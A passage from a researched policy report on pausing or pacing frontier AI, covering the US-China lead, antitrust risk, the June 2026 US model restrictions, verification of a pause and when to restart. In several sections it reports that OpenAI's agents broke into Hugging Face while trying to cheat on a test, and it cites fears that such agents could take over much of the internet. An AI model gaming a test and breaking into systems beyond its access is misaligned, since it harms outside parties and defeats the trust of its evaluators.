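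Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. One explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, is that Chinese laboratories train for the published tests, possibly without meaning to. The secret tests are probably the better guide to what the models can do.

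Stanford University's AI Index went further, saying in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this figure is of little help in deciding how long a country can pause.

Release dates also don't show how long a developer kept a model to itself. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a cofounder of the Chinese developer Zhipu expects a Chinese equivalent before the end of 2026, while the research institute IAPS forecasts one for February 2027. On these forecasts, the equivalent would arrive seven or eight months after Anthropic released Mythos, but ten to twelve months after Anthropic had the model.

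Whether a pause is safe depends on these differences. If the United States leads China by four months, a six-month American pause delays a dangerous capability by four months and lets a Chinese developer reach it two months before anyone else. With a nine-month lead, the same pause delays the capability by the full six months and leaves the United States three months ahead.

### The case for going first

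If American developers stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have less to copy. FuneralAI, in *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, points out that Chinese models that scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared only after Fable 5 was released in early June 2026. FuneralAI is a humorous blog, and the timing is weak evidence of copying. Zhipu announced GLM 5.2 on 13 June, too soon after Fable 5 for the model to have learned much from it, although it could have learned from earlier American models.

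Even followers that rely on copying would not slow down at once. If American developers paused, Chinese developers would still have months of existing American work to catch up with, and would slow down only when they reached the frontier and had to extend it themselves.

Suppose the follower in the example moves at full speed until it catches up with the leader, then slows by a quarter while it has nobody to copy. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the follower catches up in month 8 and is three months ahead when the leader resumes. The leader draws level in month 24, and nobody reaches the capability before month 36. The pause delays the capability by the full 12 months, even though the leader was only eight months ahead.

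Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, finds the objection about China weaker than Amodei does, for a similar reason. He thinks the American lead is especially large in the ability to keep pushing the frontier much further. But NDTV reports that some observers see Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as evidence that Chinese developers no longer simply copy. Nobody has tested how fast those developers would advance without an American model ahead of them.

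A pause could also help start negotiations. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to push hard for an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

This plan addresses the fear of losing the lead, but it leaves little time for diplomacy. With a seven-month lead, the United States would have to judge within months whether the talks had failed. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 was also a signal that required sacrifice, but the American government wanted new weapons, so it did not join.

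One advantage of smaller steps is that a company can repeat them. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice, and Anthropic has now had to work out which research to stop and where to move its staff. It had also held models back before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He has also written that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

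Rivals may also copy a company's restraint, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a company influences others more when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

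At least once, an AI company has followed another's lead on safety. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. Mowshowitz complains that neither has given evaluators everything it promised. The promise was also easier to match than a pause would be, because a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping work. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices.

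### The risk of changing only who is first

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In an earlier essay, which Qian quotes, he argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. President Trump has rejected any slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. His AI adviser David Sacks took Kimi K3 as proof that the United States could not risk excessive regulation.

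The same problem exists between companies. Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. During Anthropic's first delay, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude did not reach the public until March 2023. The public got a powerful chatbot from another company about as soon as it would have without Anthropic's delay.

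*Pause For Thought* adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to pause, so those that care least may take the lead. A careless new leader could then weaken everyone's rules. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

How much it matters if a company loses its lead by slowing down depends on who takes over. If Anthropic lost first place to a rival with similar safeguards, it would lose a great deal of money, but the public would be little worse off. If the new leader did not test its models for dangerous capabilities, a few weeks of extra time might not justify giving up the lead.

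Some people would therefore widen the American lead over China before using it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the lead both to gain time for managing the risks and to strengthen the United States in negotiations. It also recommends policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

A wider lead gains the United States time only if it comes from slowing the follower. In the earlier example, the follower arrives in month 32, which is the latest the leader can finish and still be first. If export controls on chips slow the follower by four months, that date moves to month 36, and the leader can pause for 12 months instead of 8. If the leader instead speeds up by four months, its lead also grows to 12 months, but the follower still arrives in month 32, so the four extra months of pause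 only make up for the four months the leader lost by speeding up.

Qian doubts that the United States' lead over China would ever seem large enough for it to slow down. When people in Washington told her that the country needed to be further ahead first, she asked how far, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that they keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up, such as its electricity supply or its engineers, even when these matter little at the frontier. Extra electricity, for example, cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

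Her evidence that few AI researchers leave comes from a period without a pause, so it does not directly test the old prediction that they would leave a country that paused for one that had not. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. American laboratories attract these researchers partly with plentiful computing power and a chance to work at the frontier, and a pause would take some of that away.

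Lifland wants the United States to pause first, even though he accepts that the American lead is too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than any estimate of the lead. If he is right, acting alone can only help to bring about an agreement with China. Amodei appears to think that a much shorter slowdown would be enough, in which case the United States might be able to do most of what is needed within its own lead.

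Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, takes a middle position. In September he told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also said companies still did not seem to be using the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

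The US government had already restricted two frontier models that summer, without any agreement with other countries. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

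The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes the company's objection that the flaw was narrow and that applying the same standard to every frontier company would essentially stop them all from releasing new models.

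In late June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Access began to return the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its new models, including GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

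These restrictions applied to the use of models. Foreign employees could no longer use the two models in their research, but the order did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. As with the pretraining delay, most of the work that leads to more capable models could continue. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and there is no evidence that it slowed American research by even that much. Critics said that it had given Chinese developers valuable time, but Zhipu announced GLM 5.2 the day after the order, so it must have done nearly all the work beforehand.

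Anthropic was more likely to lose customers than to lose its technical lead. GLM 5.2 cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5, and no American official could switch off a copy that a company had downloaded. By August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a model marketplace for developers, were Chinese and open-weight, by Mozilla's count. Price probably explains much of their popularity. Without a comparison of Anthropic's customers before and after the shutdown, nobody can tell how many left because of it.

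The order also had no published trigger, and Anthropic did not know in advance what would lead to a shutdown or what it would have to do to get a model back. Neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the resulting system a "de facto involuntary licensing regime", according to ChinaTalk. A pause that begins when a model fails an agreed safety test would at least let companies prepare and show when they had met the conditions for ending it.

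Still, the government had shown that it could withdraw a frontier model worldwide in one evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI. The order worked abroad because foreign customers reached the models through services that Anthropic could switch off.

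The government had less success with Chinese open-weight models. After the release of Kimi K3, the government planned to restrict American companies from deploying open models, according to FuneralAI. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in support of open models, and the government did not ban K3.

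## Attempts to agree on an AI slowdown across companies and countries

The American order of June 2026 cut off customers worldwide from two models, but it applied to only one company. To slow frontier AI development as a whole, several developers in at least two countries would have to accept limits together. People have proposed such agreements since 2023, but no developer is known to have slowed down under one.

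### Three years of proposals

The 2023 open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the letter also came too early because models were then too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks, and studying them to learn how to control stronger ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

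*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett also published in 2023, proposes a pause triggered by the failed safety test described earlier rather than by a common date. Felstead summarizes the plan in five steps: a model is tested, its developer pauses if it fails, others working on similar models pause too, the danger is investigated, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

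In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would put governments in charge. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until it is safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes.

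| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits would have made DeepSeek-R1 illegal, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries outside the coalition, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project that continued. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist.

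Companies had made few promises of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites an exception in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, so it would give up nothing unless they agreed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company said this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in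 Shanghai notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and that some observers therefore saw the call as a way to raise its valuation.

In July more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *FP! Week In Review #43*. The signatories included senior employees of several leading laboratories, who acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

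Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He had two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI was speeding up AI research, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

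1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of the plan's third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the plan. The first step is the only one that needs no agreement and the only one any company has begun.

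### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. An agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example, because it leaves customers with fewer goods at higher prices. A coordinated pause has the same form, since rivals agree on when to develop and release products.

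Companies that agree to slow AI development may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. An association of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that relied on such leniency could spend years in court and, if it lost, owe three times the damages.

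The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who tests all the companies' models and decides when they must pause. That is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A pause needs firm commitments, checks and some penalty for leaving if it is to last, but a plaintiff would use those terms to prove that an agreement existed.

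The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the public replies to Amodei's essay and on the employees' July letter. This looks like thin evidence of a deal, because the executives had endorsed a public proposal which said that some of the coordination would need the government's help. Still, the case shows that even talking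 about a joint slowdown can get a company sued.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei wants the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work need not wait for an exemption or a law, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Both may be right, because each company can let in evaluators without consulting its rivals, but a limit on everyone's speed requires an agreement or a law.

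The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers, who could not afford to comply with the rules. Competition law exists to prevent this, and the objection is a good argument against a general exemption. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and would have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain what kinds of safety agreement they would accept. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. But their guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and private customers could still sue.

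A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves. It would also apply to companies that refuse to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already order a slowdown with almost no preparation. The first step would be a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a five-part law that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

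Congress has not passed a law to slow AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three main proposals at the start of December, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

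### The White House accord

The leading companies have signed one joint document on safety, and it limits no one's speed. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists four things it asks of each company:

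- controls that monitor what its models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and sees that the company fixes problems

A company could do all of this while training its next model as fast as its chips allow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

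The accord could still help with a later slowdown. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law. Auditors who already know a company's training process would be well placed to check whether training had stopped. Amodei has welcomed the accord as a step towards having evaluators throughout the industry.

### Checking that others have stopped

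Chips are the easiest thing to check because a frontier model needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and few companies make them. Under the draft treaty, governments would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most people's computers.

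Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is doing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says that a centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, but the resulting agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. Scher and colleagues would therefore put inspectors inside data centres while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one.

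Counting chips also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to do more with each one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A limit on training also doesn't cover improvements from giving a finished model more computing time per question.

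The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, which is much harder to check because an idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a treaty might also have to ban research that would help developers evade inspection, such as methods for training one model on many scattered groups of chips. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people who could do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. That might work where researchers can speak freely, but it would be less reassuring about a secret government project, which the biologists' moratorium of 1974 could not rule out either.

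Embedded evaluators can see plans, experiments and unreleased models, which satellites cannot. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Companies have withheld some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They would presumably be even more reluctant to admit evaluators from a rival country. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, The American Conservative reports. Accenture may hesitate to accuse a client that pays it so much.

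Even a willing company might not know how to show that it had slowed down. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, an agreement would work better if it limited things people can count, such as chips or days of waiting, though these track progress only roughly.

#### How good the checks have to be

Verification can miss some violations as long as it detects a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how early that is. In its main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If both countries pause and the follower cheats, the leader has 12 months to detect the cheating and restart.

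The longer the pause lasts, the less time a cheating follower needs to catch up, because both countries keep installing chips. In the model, their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that started cheating two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Inspectors would have to detect the cheating sooner, which costs more. Both countries gain from the pause, but at some point the necessary monitoring costs more than one of them gains, and that country no longer has a reason to stay in it.

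| Terms of the pause | How long both countries have reason to stay |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified extra safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain or lose, so month 18.9 is too unreliable to plan around. The pattern is more credible than the numbers, and it gives governments a reason to develop cheaper inspections before they sign an agreement. It also suggests that a long pause should limit new chips as well as training, because growth in computing power shortens the warning. The model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. A country that opens its data centres also exposes secrets, which its government may care about more.

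### Who gains from a common date

A pause that starts everywhere on the same date leaves the competitors in the same order. Both the leader and the follower in the previous section's example gain safety, but the leader keeps its whole eight-month lead, while the follower has to accept second place for as long as the pause lasts.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). American critics make a similar objection about companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Karpf does not want its chief executive to decide how fast everyone else may go.

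A common ceiling would suit followers better than a common stopping date. The leader would stop where it is, and the follower could keep working until it reached the same level, which takes eight months in the example. France and China got something like this in the 1990s, when they finished their nuclear tests before signing the test ban. The other powers could tolerate that because they had already tested far more. An AI leader, however, would give up its whole lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

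A follower would most readily accept terms that make it equal to the leader, but those terms are also the hardest to enforce. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries have equally capable models, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day. The agreement then holds only if a short lead would not give the cheater a decisive advantage.

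The leader could instead keep its lead and compensate the followers. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join an agreement. A follower that could use the leader's best models would lose much less by staying behind. Small companies could be handled more simply, with a rule that applies only to the largest training runs. They would be free to grow until they approached the frontier, although the leading companies will complain that this lets them catch up.

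### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits in November. The White House announcement gave no date for opening the channel, according to the Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026). It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

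Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also did not want to work more closely with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than the four to nine months in most estimates from 2026. If he is right, the United States could slow down more than most experts think without falling behind. He drew the opposite conclusion, presumably because he wants to keep the whole lead rather than use some of it to slow down.

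Chinese leaders sound more willing, but they want different things. When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies could otherwise use without importing them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

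The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither side announced any limit on how fast it would develop AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

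Export controls make an agreement harder to reach, and Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating. He also backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain Chinese AI. He reasons that a longer lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down. To Beijing, the same policy looks like a request to stop advancing while the United States hinders China's progress.

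*Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a model of this problem from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Two countries race, and each weighs the prize for winning against the cost of losing control of AI. Depending on these values and the gap between them, one of four situations results:

- Both countries pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
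- The leader pauses, and the follower sprints to overtake it.

The article argues that Amodei's plan assumes the last situation and tries to fix it with export controls. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Statements such as Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" make matters worse, because the larger the prize seems, the fewer agreements either side will find worth keeping.

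If that is right, the incident channel could matter more than its vague terms suggest. A detailed American account of the Hugging Face attack might do more than speeches to persuade Chinese officials that they could lose control of their own systems. But the United States would have to share embarrassing information with a rival, and Trump has said he does not want to open up. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argued that the two countries should at least begin to discuss pacing, because recent incidents had given both a reason to worry and it would be foolish not to try.

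The United States may also have less to fear from moving first than Trump believes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and published methods, smuggle chips, and save money by using techniques American companies have already proved. Since an American slowdown would leave them less to follow, the article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement. This is encouraging for a modest slowdown soon, but a pause of several years would outlast even a 14-month lead and so would still need China's cooperation.

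A pause by the United States and China would eventually need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by those two alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards. A UN process would give those countries a voice, but it would be slow, and the United States and China could ignore it. Starting with those two and adding others later seems more practical, and is much like what the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

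### When to start again

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Most proposals are clearest about the trigger. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions when researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls against misuse are in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to build the technology. The last condition is easy to check, but the others depend on judgement, and a government that wants to restart will find experts who judge that they have been met.

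People also disagree about how long a pause needs to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Scher and colleagues fear that even five years might not be enough. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Fixed dates avoid arguments about whether researchers have met a condition. But a five-year pause is more than three times as long as the one in the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or tight limits on new chips.

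Restarting could be more dangerous than never pausing if everyone resumes at full speed. In that model, computing power would grow roughly ninefold during an 18.9-month pause, and research at the same level of capability would then go about three times as fast as before. The safety research done during the pause would have to outweigh the danger of that faster progress. Each side would also want to be ready first, as the Soviet Union was in 1961.

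The parties could avoid a sudden restart by lifting the limits in stages. They might raise the permitted size of a training run a little, jointly test the resulting models, and raise it again only if the models passed. A failed test would delay the next stage without ending the agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a somewhat similar scheme that deals with one dangerous capability at a time.

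Someone would still have to decide whether a model had passed. The draft treaty gives control to an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. If both must agree to raise the limit, either can block it indefinitely, and a government that expects this may prefer to leave the treaty. The limit would do little to restrain either country if one could raise it alone. The bird flu researchers of 2012 avoided the question by letting each country restart separately. The resulting gap of about four weeks did little harm in virology, but it could matter more in AI, where some companies are four weeks apart or less.

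## Where the comparison with epidemics holds and where it fails

The parts of an epidemic and of a pause on technology correspond roughly as follows.

| In an epidemic | In a pause on technology | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | Dangerous capabilities | Both can grow fast, but only infections can fall to zero |
| Lockdown | Halt to training or experiments | Both slow growth only while they last |
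| Infected travellers | Published methods, copied models, researchers who move | A technology can also appear without any of these |
| Confirmed cases | Test results, chips, reported training runs | Developers can hide their work |
| Susceptible people | Unused chips and methods | An epidemic uses up susceptible people, while chips keep arriving |
| Vaccines and treatments | Safety research and safeguards | Close, if researchers make progress during the pause |
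| An unvaccinated district | A developer or country outside the pause | Similar in effect, but frontier developers are few |
| Nothing similar | A lead over rivals | The most important difference |

### What carries over

Delay is dangerous whenever growth compounds. When COVID-19 cases in Europe were doubling every three days, waiting a week meant about five times as many. In Gan's scenario for AI, three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month sprint. A government that decided to act in month 15 and then needed three months to pass a law would have run most of the risk before its pause began. This timing is an assumption, but if it is right, a pause planned for the last safe moment could start too late. The American order of June 2026 shut off two models in an evening. Stopping research at several companies would take longer, and reaching an agreement with China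 would take longer than that.

One lax government can undo the restraint of many others. In the simulated epidemics, lax governments with a tenth of the population raised infections more than fivefold. In a real outbreak, poliovirus from northern Nigeria reached about 20 countries. No comparable measurement exists for AI. The best evidence is that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in 2026, which shows that harm can reach people who had no part in building the system.

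The value of the time gained also depends on what people do with it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Suppose the leader is six months of full-speed work above the threshold, and the threshold rises half as fast as the leader can advance. The leader then has to pause for 12 months before the threshold catches up. If safety research also stopped, the threshold would stay where it was, and a pause of any length would only postpone the danger.

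Anthropic's delay is an example of how a developer can use the time. UA.News reports that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. But a pause also delays the more advanced models that some safety researchers want to study, an objection *Pause For Thought* reports from the 2023 debate. Vaccine developers face a milder version of this problem, since their trials need some people to catch the disease.

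### Infections fall, but knowledge stays

In the earlier two-region example, lockdowns on the same dates eventually ended the outbreak, but only because infected people recovered. People who know how to build a model keep that knowledge. Capability at best stays level during a pause, and it rises again afterwards, so no schedule of pauses can bring it to zero.

The timing of pauses can still affect how fast a technology advances. Suppose two equal laboratories in different countries can each advance it by one step a month, but duplicate each other's work when both are active. Each pauses for six months a year. If they pause in the same months, the technology advances six steps a year. If they take turns and each can copy everything the other has done, it advances twelve, because one of them is always working from the latest result. If they learn nothing from each other, each advances six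 steps whichever months it pauses. Bad timing therefore does harm only if knowledge crosses the border, just as in an epidemic it does harm only if infected people cross.

A government can delete a model's weights or dismantle a weapon, but the published methods and the people who understand them remain. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon for 34 years, yet it still has working warheads and the data from its earlier explosions.

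The danger at a given level of capability can fall during a pause. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Existing models still pose some danger during the pause, though less as safety knowledge grows. A pause is therefore like developing a vaccine during an outbreak that nobody can fully stop.

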